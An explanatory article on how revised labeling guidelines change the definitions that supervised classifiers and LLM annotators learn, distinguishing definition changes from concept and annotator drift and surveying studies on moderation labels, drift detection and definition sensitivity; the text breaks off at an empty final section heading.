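# How changes in labeling guidelines alter what trained classifiers are aligned to

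## Labeling guidelines and the classifiers trained on them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or comments into harassment and everything else. Most classifiers are built with supervised machine learning. People called annotators first label thousands of examples by hand, and a training algorithm then adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, until the model's outputs come close to those labels. The annotators follow a labeling guideline, which consists of written instructions on what belongs in each category and how to decide borderline cases.

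Organizations revise their labeling guidelines, sometimes many times. A revision that alters the rule for assigning labels is a definition change, which means that an unchanged item can have a new correct label. The classifier keeps applying the old rule, usually under the same category name, until someone retrains it or supplies the new rule in some other way. The test that should reveal the mismatch may also use old labels. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots have the same problem, since they also learn from human judgments made under written instructions.

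### From guideline to flag

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for harmful content, and harassment is one of its categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first released in August 2022) describes how the company built an early version. The paper's taxonomy defined harassment as content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", or that makes harassment more likely. Suppose a user posts, "Here is her number. Ring it every hour tonight." An annotator using the 2022 definition should mark the post as harassment, even though none of its words are rude, because readers could use it to torment someone.

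The training set pairs each text with the annotator's answer, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Choosing texts at random would have been wasteful because harassment was rare in OpenAI's traffic, and annotators applied the label to only 0.55% of randomly chosen samples. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, selecting texts that the current model scored as likely violations or classified with low confidence. This raised the share of harassment among the labeled samples to 6.41%. They then trained a language model on the labeled texts to return a number between 0 and 1 for each of eight categories.

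To turn the classifier's number into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the system flags a message. A lower threshold catches more harassment but also flags more innocent messages. A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights and threshold have not changed since training.

Developers test the classifier against a gold set, a stored collection of texts that have trusted labels and that the model did not see in training. In a hypothetical gold set of 10,000 messages, 55 (0.55%) are labeled as harassment. The classifier flags 60 messages, including 40 of those 55.

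- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 / 60, or about 67%.
- Recall is the share of labeled harassment that the classifier found: 40 / 55, or about 73%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (40 + 9,925) / 10,000, or 99.65%.

The last figure is high but means very little, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.45%. Markov and colleagues encountered this problem when they audited their annotators, so they dropped the plain agreement rate. For each category, they instead drew ten texts that annotators had labeled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%, and computed the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (about 0.70 in the example above).

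Which kind of error matters more depends on the use. For *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) built a collection of medical abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to screen candidates for relevance. Among 1,383 abstracts that people also checked, the model correctly selected 755, let in 113 irrelevant ones and missed 17 relevant ones, for 87% precision, 98% recall and 91% accuracy. They accepted the false positives because, with so rare a disease, losing a relevant abstract would have been worse than reading some irrelevant ones.

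### What "correct" means

All of these figures take the gold labels as the truth, and the gold labels come from a guideline. So does the number that the classifier returns. Suppose the training set holds many messages much like the one with the phone number, and annotators marked a share *p* of them as harassment. The usual training penalty, log loss, for a model that outputs *q* on such messages averages

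−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), so *q* = *p*. If annotators applied the label to seven in ten of these messages, an output of 0.7 has the lowest penalty. The score therefore estimates the probability that an annotator working under that guideline would apply the label. It does not measure whether the message is harassment in a sense the guideline left out.

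Real scores only approximate this. For example, active learning gives the training set a much higher share of harassment than the traffic contains, which raises raw scores, and developers have to correct for it. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan described the corrected scores of a later OpenAI model as the probability that content "violates the relevant policies". The meaning of a score therefore depends on the policies. If they change and the model does not, a score of 0.7 still estimates the probability that content violates the old policies, not the new ones.

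A model is aligned to a definition when its decisions match the labels that the definition, correctly applied, would give. Markov and colleagues reported results that fit this view when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a rival service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They used a measure that summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. On harassment, in a test set labeled under OpenAI's taxonomy, OpenAI's model scored 0.62 and Perspective scored 0.39. On Jigsaw's set of "toxic" comments, Perspective scored higher, at 0.98 to OpenAI's 0.93. They concluded that training labels and test labels need the same taxonomy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taxonomy, though, because the two test sets also contain different kinds of text and the two services' categories match only roughly.

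When a guideline leaves room for judgment, annotators also shape the definition by how they apply it. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what was hate speech.

### Where a definition is stored

By the time a classifier is running, its definition exists in at least five places.

- The guideline text, which an editor can change in an afternoon.
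- The label archive, meaning all past labels kept for training, often made under several versions of the guideline. Updating it means finding the affected set, the items whose correct label differs between the old and the new definition, and labeling those again.
- The gold set, which needs the same treatment. Developers have a reason to leave it alone, because scores from different months are comparable only on an unchanged test.
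- The trained weights, together with the threshold. New weights require a new round of training.
- The category's public name, which customers have written into their own software and which a provider can't change without breaking something.

These need not change together, and OpenAI's harassment category shows how far apart their dates can be. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Moderation*, describes harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". Read literally, this description could now exclude the message with the phone number, which asks for calls but contains no harassing language. Abuse aimed at chess players as a group, which the guide expressly counts as harassment, fits the new wording more easily than the old wording, which refers to individuals. These are one-sentence public descriptions, and annotators work from longer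 instructions, so it is unclear how many examples the change affects.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2026, documents a model from September 2024. For test data, it links to the public set that accompanied the 2022 paper, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022). When an index of software projects checked that set in January 2025, its files had last changed on August 9, 2022. The June document also reports scores for "illicit" content, a category that the 2022 taxonomy did not have, so some of the labels must come from elsewhere. It reports a harassment score of 0.83, compared with 0.62 in the 2022 paper. Some of that gain may come from a better model and some from different labels, but the document doesn't make clear which definition of harassment OpenAI used to compute the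 score.

Customers who set their own thresholds also determine part of the definition. Kivlichan expected scores to be much more consistent across future models, but OpenAI warns in its guide that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### Why organizations revise their guidelines

Guidelines often change because of a case that nobody foresaw. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on labeling for automated driving, where annotators mark the objects in camera and sensor recordings. One expert recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Another worked with a list of categories that lacked trams because it came from the United States. Writing more rules in advance makes guidelines longer, and an expert at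 an annotation company, who said the company frequently revises its clients' guidelines, argued that annotators should not have to read 140 pages.

Guidelines also often change because annotators disagree. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases that outside annotators and internal auditors had labeled differently. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. Harassment was difficult enough to label that they held the category back from the public service in 2022 for further work. Some teams abolish a category that remains difficult. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, Öhman and colleagues, 2023) advises considering a merger when annotators keep arguing over a category or the model keeps failing on it, provided that the merged category still serves the application. Such a merger changes the definition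 to fit what people and models can reliably tell apart.

Changes can also come from outside the labeling team. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy had a subcategory for depictions of sexual acts that could be illegal if they happened in real life "today", and a footnote tied this to US law, so a new statute could change the correct labels without anyone editing the guideline. Medical guidelines depend on how physicians classify diseases, and those classifications change. Business policy matters too. Stollenwerk and colleagues stress that the intended product determines what annotators should mark, so a change in the product can require different labels.

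Few projects publish their labeling rules from both before and after a revision, but Dao and colleagues did so for seven changes they made while two annotators marked medical terms in the prion abstracts.

| Expression in the abstract | Early practice | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| *brain* | not an anatomical location | anatomical location |
| *died*, *death* | not a complication | complication |
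| *Heidenhain variant* | not sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease |
| *FLAIR*, *DWI* and similar MRI terms | imaging test | imaging sequence |
| *pathologically* | not an autopsy mention | autopsy mention |
| *12 months after onset of symptoms* | no consistent division | *12 months* is a duration, *onset of symptoms* a time point |
| *sensitivity of 61%* | often the whole phrase | only *61%* |

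Some of these changes bring new items into a category, and one moves items from one category to another. The last change affects scores even though it looks trivial, because the project's scoring rule gives a model credit only if it marks exactly the right words with the right type. A model trained on the early practice would mark *sensitivity of 61%*, which would count as both a false alarm and a miss against the final gold set. The project's published list of categories still gives "sensitivity of 85%" as its example of a sensitivity mention. The extra words may be there as context for the number, or the example may be left over from the earlier practice.

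Dao and colleagues applied the final rules to the labels of all 247 training abstracts, so the released data follow a single definition. However, they kept no separate frozen copies of the two annotators' early labels, so nobody can tell from the release alone how many labels the seven changes affected. *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a set of news sentences labeled for whether they express cause and effect, does include a count of changed labels. Its curator searched earlier rounds for examples that major guideline changes might affect and discussed them with all the annotators, who then changed 33 labels.

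That kind of repair is feasible in a small research project. For larger ones, *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) separates updates, which clarify a guideline without contradicting it, from modifications, which contradict existing rules or labels and require a team to review or discard old annotations. But a clarification can also make old labels wrong, for example when the guideline didn't mention scooters and annotators decided for themselves how to label them. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that a script can drop a category or merge two of them in the existing labels, whereas most other late changes require correcting earlier labels by hand.

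For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners, three of whom described abrupt shifts in their data after the annotation procedure changed. A team that has no method for converting old labels to the new standard loses much of its data, as had happened to one of the three. Côté and colleagues call these shifts "annotation drift" and use the same term for the gradual effect of staff turnover. However, new staff who interpret an unchanged guideline differently produce annotator drift, while a new procedure that alters the rule is a definition change. The two can look identical in an archive that stores only the labels. *Best Practices* recommends putting an effective date in the guideline's title and file name, which helps to distinguish them if the labels are dated too. In 2025, Saeeda and colleagues still found missing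 version control among the causes of poor guidance.

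## A changed definition compared with other kinds of drift

A classifier's error rate can rise, and annotators can start applying a label more often, without anyone having changed the definition. Different causes need different repairs. If users have started writing about new topics, the old labels are still correct and the team needs to add more labeled examples, whereas if the definition has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong and need to be corrected.

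### The affected set

Let *x* be an item together with everything the labeling rule may take into account, such as a post with its date or a payment with its amount and destination. A rule Q gives each item its correct label, Q(*x*). A definition change replaces Q_old with Q_new over the same items, and the affected set is

{*x* : Q_old(*x*) ≠ Q_new(*x*)}.

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, defines the set this way for stored records. For example, if a bank labels payments above 5,000 as suspicious and then lowers the threshold to 3,000, only payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 get a new label.

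The size of the edit is a poor guide to how many payments fall in that range. Out of 100,000 payments, a bank whose customers mostly buy groceries might have 300 in the range, while a bank that serves used-car dealers might have 30,000. An editor could also add a clause to the original rule, such as "or above 8,000 if the recipient is abroad", and affect no payments, because those payments already exceed 5,000.

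Lowering a limit only adds items to the category, but many revisions also remove some. In another of Lamaakal's examples, the old policy flags payments that are above 5,000 or foreign. The new policy flags payments that are above a lower limit and involve a device mismatch, as well as payments to blocked merchants. A domestic payment of 6,000 from the customer's usual phone to an ordinary shop is no longer flagged, while one of 3,500 from an unfamiliar device may now be. If a share *g* of all items enters the category and a share *l* leaves it, the affected share is *g* + *l*, but prevalence changes by *g* − *l*. If 2% enter and 2% leave, prevalence stays the same, but 4% of the old labels are wrong under the new policy.

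Lamaakal also distinguishes the information the rule uses from the information the deployed model receives. If the model has no device data, two payments with identical inputs can have different correct labels under the new policy, so retraining would leave errors even if the new labels were perfect.

### Changes that leave the rule alone

Researchers call most of these problems concept drift. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) uses a common formal definition, under which concept drift is any change over time in P(X, Y), the joint probability distribution of inputs X and labels Y. This distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. Many writers reserve the term for changes in P(Y|X). A definition change alters P(Y|X) and can leave P(X) unchanged, but other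 events can do the same.

| Kind of change | Example | Correct label of a stored item | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition change | harassment now includes abuse of groups | changes in the affected set | can stay the same |
| Change in the inputs | users start discussing an election | stays the same | change |
| Change in class frequency | a campaign triples the share of spam | stays the same | usually change |
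| Change in what an input signifies | a harmless emoji becomes a code for drugs | stays the same, though a new post with the same text may need another label | can stay the same |
| Random label error | an annotator presses the wrong key | stays the same | stay the same |
| Annotator drift | tired annotators let mild insults pass | stays the same | stay the same |
| Adapting adversary | spammers misspell "free" to avoid a filter | stays the same | usually change |

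Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, mention "annotating criteria" as one source of differences between datasets, but none of the seven concept-drift datasets they tabulate changes for that reason. The causes they list include climate, electricity demand, lighting and the skill of chess players. Nobody announces changes like these, so it makes sense to build methods that detect them from the data.

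Adversaries can cause drift that closely resembles a definition change. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, points out that an attacker may keep the inputs looking normal. A fraudster who copies a customer's usual purchases changes the probability that such purchases are fraudulent, P(Y|X). But the bank still defines fraud as unauthorized payments, and last year's payments keep their labels.

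### Some hard cases

Suppose a guideline prohibits slurs against ethnic groups, and users invent a new one. The guideline already covers the new slur, so the definition hasn't changed, though a frozen model may miss the word because it wasn't in the training data. Users may also give an old, harmless word a hateful sense, so that identical text needs a different label from one year to the next. In an archive that stores only text, this looks just like a definition change, but posts from before the shift keep their labels, so *x* has to include the date. If the guideline instead uses a list of banned words, a new slur is outside the category until an editor adds it, and adding it changes the definition.

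A team might hire a stricter reviewer who marks mild insults that colleagues leave unmarked. If the guideline settles whether mild insults count, this is annotator drift, like other effects of staff turnover. If it doesn't, neither the new reviewer nor the colleagues are making an error, and the label depends on who is reviewing.

A case is harder to classify when a supervisor tells annotators in a meeting to stop counting insults between friends but doesn't edit the guideline. If the supervisor has the authority to decide what counts, this is better described as a definition change than as annotator drift, even though the text is unchanged. All the annotators receive the same new rule on the same day, and earlier labels on such insults are out of date. If the supervisor was only correcting a misreading, the rule never changed and the earlier labels were errors. The guideline's version number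 stays the same in both cases.

### When clear cases become rare

Annotators can also widen a category without being told to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share began to fall from 50% after 200 dots and was 6% from the 351st dot on. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

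The effect persisted when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they told them to stay consistent, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. Increasing the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% had the opposite effect, and students called fewer dots blue. In another experiment, 84 students reviewed research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

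In a labeling project, this would be annotator drift, and it would mean that how a team selects items can affect their labels. For example, OpenAI's active learning made harassment far more common among the labeled texts than in the company's traffic. If the results of the dot experiments also hold for labeling text, annotators might apply a narrower idea of harassment to those texts than to a random sample.

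Levari's results may not carry over to data labeling, because the students had no written rule for what counts as blue and nobody told them whether their answers were right. Feedback seems to matter a great deal. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes classification experiments in which people widened a rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they learned after each answer whether it was correct. The paper also pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding weapons in baggage scans. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and the shift was larger in comparisons with feedback after every trial. A likely reason is that most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

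Studies with medical images give weaker support for widening. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, which used pictures of skin lesions, people without feedback widened the category only slightly. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues report that neither novices nor experts shifted significantly without feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common. A team therefore can't predict the direction of the shift from prevalence alone. Annotators who rarely learn whether they were right might widen a rare category, and those who are constantly corrected might narrow it.

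### Measuring annotator drift

One way to measure drift is to show annotators some of their earlier items again without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two annotators judged whether each of 1,000 uses was annoying or legitimate. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 (84%).

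The direction of the changes helps separate drift from random error. Random errors should go both ways, whereas an annotator who is becoming stricter should mostly change labels in one direction. The first annotator changed three repeats to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it, which is too few to tell drift from noise.

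Under the same instructions, the second annotator labeled 10.0% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the second batch, compared with 5.6% in the first. The hidden repeats could not detect such a jump, because each repeat came from the same batch as its original. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested for it directly. The evidence for a real shift is fairly weak, since the annotator's upward trend over the whole task misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

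The instructions told annotators to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them, for whatever reason, so an annotator who becomes more irritable and marks more uses is still following the guideline correctly. When a guideline defines a category by the annotator's own reaction, a change in the annotator also changes the correct label, so no test can separate the two changes.

### What automatic monitors can detect

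Companies often run drift detectors on deployed models. Supervised detectors compare the model's decisions with fresh labels. Unsupervised detectors use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which is much cheaper. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised detectors rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) tend to change together. These detectors miss a change in P(Y|X) when the inputs stay the same.

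A frozen model's score is a fixed function of the inputs, and so is anything calculated from inputs and scores, including the model's average confidence or the disagreement among several frozen models. If P(X) is unchanged, the distribution of every such quantity is also unchanged, so an alarm based on any of them will go off as often as it would have without the new definition.

Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored the loans of the next ten years, while four monitors tracked the borrowers' data and the model's scores. Solozobov then switched the recorded outcome, default or no default, for up to 25% of the loans in a year. All four monitors returned exactly the same values as before because they never used the outcomes, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The unaltered data are more informative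 about practice. Borrowers and lending standards had changed, so all four monitors were already above their alarm thresholds in every year from 2012 to 2018, and a new definition of default would have made no difference to those alarms.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, proposed a detector that tracks changes in P(Y|X) indirectly, without labels. It can work when those changes also alter the inputs, as many real changes do. A definition change may eventually alter the inputs too, for example when users read a new policy and reword their posts. But the detector would then be responding to the users' behavior, perhaps weeks after the revision.

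Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a more elaborate system for toxic comments. It monitors five things:

- changes in the text, measured by short sequences of characters;
- attacks on identity groups, as marked by annotators;
- the model's uncertainty;
- the amount of toxicity that the model predicts;
- the share of all comments that are toxic but that the model misses.

A test on Civil Comments, a public dataset, compared comments from 2017 with earlier ones. Three measurements that depend on human labels crossed their thresholds: the rate of identity attacks, their average score, and the share of missed toxic comments. The four measurements that used only text or model outputs stayed below theirs.

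A change in definition alone could produce the same pattern, and DriftGuard could not distinguish the two. Its measure of identity attacks would rise if users attacked more people, if a new guideline counted more remarks as attacks, or if annotators became stricter. Xin and colleagues note that labels may not be immediately available in live use, and suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement among models, and lists of high-risk words. Delayed reviews could reflect a new definition, but disagreement among frozen models or an old word list could not. Xin and colleagues list policy changes among the real-world conditions their offline tests did not cover.

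Labels made under the new rule reveal the mismatch, but they can take a long time to arrive. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Detecting the mismatch also takes many labels when the revision affects few items. If it affects one item in 200, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about five affected items.

The organization doesn't need to wait for prediction errors to reveal the change, because it chose the revision and knows when it took effect. Lamaakal argues that relying on those errors discards this information, and that detecting a change doesn't identify which old labels are wrong. When both versions of a rule are precise enough to run on stored records, comparing their results identifies the affected records, and Lamaakal bases a relabeling method on this comparison. If the guidelines are written in ordinary prose, people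 or a model that can read them usually have to reconsider the borderline items.

All this depends on the people who maintain the model hearing about the decision. The supervisor's spoken instruction about insults between friends also has an exact date, but if nobody writes it down, an engineer who later notices a drop in harassment labels will have to ask the annotators what they remember.

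## How far labels follow the wording of a definition

A script can apply a new payment limit, but most guidelines need an annotator to read and apply the new text. Annotators may keep their earlier idea of harassment and label as before, so that a classifier trained on the new labels still learns the old definition. Labels may also change when someone rewords a question without changing the rule. Researchers have found signs of both problems in people and in the language models that now do much annotation work. The same problems may also arise when people follow instructions for comparing chatbot answers.

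### The same rule, asked in two ways

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, each prohibiting anything with at least one of three features. An apartment building's pet code, for instance, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The other codes covered clothing for an office or school, school meals, and comments in an online forum. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 crowd workers labeled each item in each of two conditions.

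In the normative condition, workers read the pet code and judged whether the dog in the photograph violated it. In the descriptive condition, workers never saw the code. They answered separate questions about whether the dog was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Since the code prohibits exactly those features, one would expect both procedures to give the same labels.

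In all four settings, the descriptive answers implied more violations. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points (three to four workers out of 20) for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that divided the descriptive group, the two groups differed significantly on 63.3%.

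Part of the gap could arise because a yes to any one of the three questions implies a violation. If each question draws a mistaken yes from 5% of workers, independently of the others, about 14% of workers will imply a violation where there is none. But 11 of the 12 individual features also got more yes answers in the descriptive condition, so this can't be the whole explanation. A further group answered the descriptive questions after learning what they were for (in the case of pets, finding dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces"). Their labels still differed from the normative ones, so missing context doesn't explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes means that somebody has broken a rule, but they did not test this directly.

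The gap also appeared in classifiers trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them all on new items with normative labels. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than those trained on normative labels and wrongly flagged more items. On average, using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data or removing 50 to 95% of it.

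The pet code was the same in both conditions, so the definition, in the sense used here, did not change. A team that replaced "Does this break the rule?" with a checklist of features would still shift its labels, and a team that computes labels from recorded attributes might too. The shift would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic than in this experiment, because the researchers picked items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature, and many of those items are close calls.

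### What people do with a different definition

Other experiments changed the definition itself. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 people in the United States to read six news articles each and rate them from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, participants were randomly given one of three scholarly definitions, in a short or a long version. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about using grammar to shift responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Changing the definitions of gender, political and context bias also shifted ratings detectably, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The long versions, which added explanation and examples without changing the concept, changed ratings only for linguistic bias, from 3.24 to 3.50.

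People therefore respond to a change of concept, at least on average. But two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by an average of 1.36 points, which is more than the largest shift between definitions. A team would need many ratings to see the effect of such a revision. It should look first at the borderline articles, whose ratings shifted more than those of the clear ones for three of the four kinds of bias.

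There is also evidence that people can read a definition and still use their own. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 internet users 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Some saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct above every tweet, and they called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech. The others, who went by their own opinion, called 40.3% hate speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. The two groups also largely agreed on which tweets were the worst (the correlation was 0.895). The rule had a clearer effect on whether people wanted tweets banned. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of them, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

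*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compared a short definition with detailed guidelines. Three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for annotators who went by their personal feelings, 0.15 for those given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 for those given detailed guidelines. The tweets that divided annotators did not differ systematically between the first two groups.

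Changing a definition seems most likely to leave human annotators' labels unchanged when the definition is only a sentence or two long and leaves most cases to their judgment. Editing one word of such a definition may do very little. Detailed guidelines are much more likely to replace annotators' own views. However, each participant in these experiments saw only one version of the instructions. Annotators who have applied an old rule for months may have more trouble adopting a new one than people who never learned the old rule, and none of these studies tested that.

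Longer instructions do not always produce better labels. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators mark instruments in surgical images. Longer written instructions, with counterexamples and notes on unusual cases, gave no significant improvement over a minimal text. When the researchers added example pictures to the long text, the odds of a severe error (an annotation that scored zero against the reference) were 0.37 times those with the minimal text. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, likewise found no clear effect when they reworded vague instructions for marking the important words in a text. Workers did mark longer stretches of text when the sample annotations were longer. A revision that changes the prose but keeps the old examples may therefore leave the more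 influential part of the guideline unchanged.

### Language models and the paraphrase control

Wessel and colleagues also gave their definitions to four language models, whose ratings varied more with the definition than people's did. The largest difference between definitions was usually 1.3 to 4 times as large for the models as for people. The exception was the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which gave nearly every article the lowest rating for gender bias under every definition. If a team replaces its human annotators with a language model, the next revision of the guideline may change more labels than earlier revisions did.

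Language models often answer differently when someone merely rephrases a question, so when two definitions produce different labels, the cause might be their wording rather than their rules. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two effects in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*.

The experiment used 25 competing definitions of six concepts from published codebooks and studies, with five for protest and four for each of the others. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labeled the same texts under each definition of a concept. They could choose "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", with the last reserved for texts that lacked a fact the definition required, such as the size of a crowd. Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two competing definitions,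 averaged over all pairs of definitions for the concept.

As a control, the researchers paraphrased seven of the definitions twice, changing the words but keeping the rule. The paraphrase floor is the share of texts that get different labels under two wordings of the same definition. Definition sensitivity would be hard to interpret without it. If a new definition changed 15% of the labels and a paraphrase changed 14%, the new rule would have had hardly any effect beyond that of the new wording.

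| Concept | Definition sensitivity, range over the three models | Paraphrase floor, range over the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

Sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor for every concept in every model. This is good evidence that the models used the rules in the definitions. In one example, about a dozen people protested outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. All three models included the event under a definition that counts demonstrations of three or more people and excluded it under one that requires at least 50, giving that minimum as their reason.

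The rows of the table are not directly comparable because Mamaev and colleagues chose the protest and assassination texts to include disputed cases, reused the assassination texts for terrorism, and drew the other texts at random. Random texts contain little hate speech, so there was little to disagree about, and no model included more than 3.3% of them under any definition. But a small share of all texts can be a large share of a rare category. Gemma included about 2 of the 600 texts (0.3%) under one definition of hate speech and about 17 (2.8%) under another.

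The experiment also measured only whether labels changed, and some of the changes must have been errors. Two definitions of assassination were identical except that the stricter one counted only attacks that killed the target. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the broader one, yet 4.5 to 9.6% of the texts that a model labeled "include" under the stricter definition did not get that label under the broader one.

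### The 61% figure

The highest sensitivity in the table, 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, is misleading. Some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, which the single-sentence claims used as texts didn't supply. Sonnet also received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. It labeled practically every text "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under another, so the labels for those two definitions differed on 99.7% of the texts. When the researchers reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels switched from "indeterminate" to "exclude".

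The floor of 22.2% has the same cause. With the original wording of one definition, Sonnet labeled four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and the rest "exclude". With each of the two paraphrases, it labeled everything "exclude". The labels therefore differed between the original and each paraphrase on a third of the texts and were identical between the paraphrases, which gives an average difference of 22.2% across the three pairs. Mamaev and colleagues note that the sample is effectively twelve batches, not 600 texts. When they recalculated the gap between sensitivity and floor on that basis, its 95% confidence interval ran from 17.8 to 59.7 points.

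The figure is even less informative for a classifier that has to answer yes or no. Sonnet included at most 0.8% of the claims under any of the four definitions, so if a team treated "indeterminate" as "no", the labels from any two definitions could differ on at most 1.6% of the claims. The highest sensitivity without this problem is Gemma's 53.7% on assassination.

### A provider revises its own definition

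Most of these comparisons use definitions by different scholars, which may differ more than two editions of one guideline do. One pair, from the Crowd Counting Consortium, is closer to an ordinary revision. The consortium, which records protests in the United States, tightened its definition of protest between 2021 and 2024, and the later edition no longer covers labor strikes or the pickets of striking workers. All three models counted a picket by dozens of nurses at the start of a hospital strike as a protest under the 2021 edition but not under the 2024 edition.

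Across 3,249 texts, the new edition changed 9.7% of Gemma's labels, 13.0% of Qwen's and 20.3% of Sonnet's. Those figures are less than twice the paraphrase floors for protest, which the researchers had measured on two other definitions, so new wording alone might account for a good part of the changes. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that the stricter rule had an effect, because there is no reason to expect a paraphrase to move labels mostly one way. Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way, Qwen moved 284 and 8, and Sonnet moved 309 and 14.

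After the revision, the share of texts counted as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3% for Gemma and from 66.1% to 57.6% for Qwen. Sonnet's share fell only from 72.0% to 70.3%, even though Sonnet changed the most labels, so its total understates the effect of the revision. Moves between "include" and "exclude" alone would have lowered Sonnet's share by about 9 points, so a net of roughly 240 texts must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include".

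### When a model keeps its earlier idea

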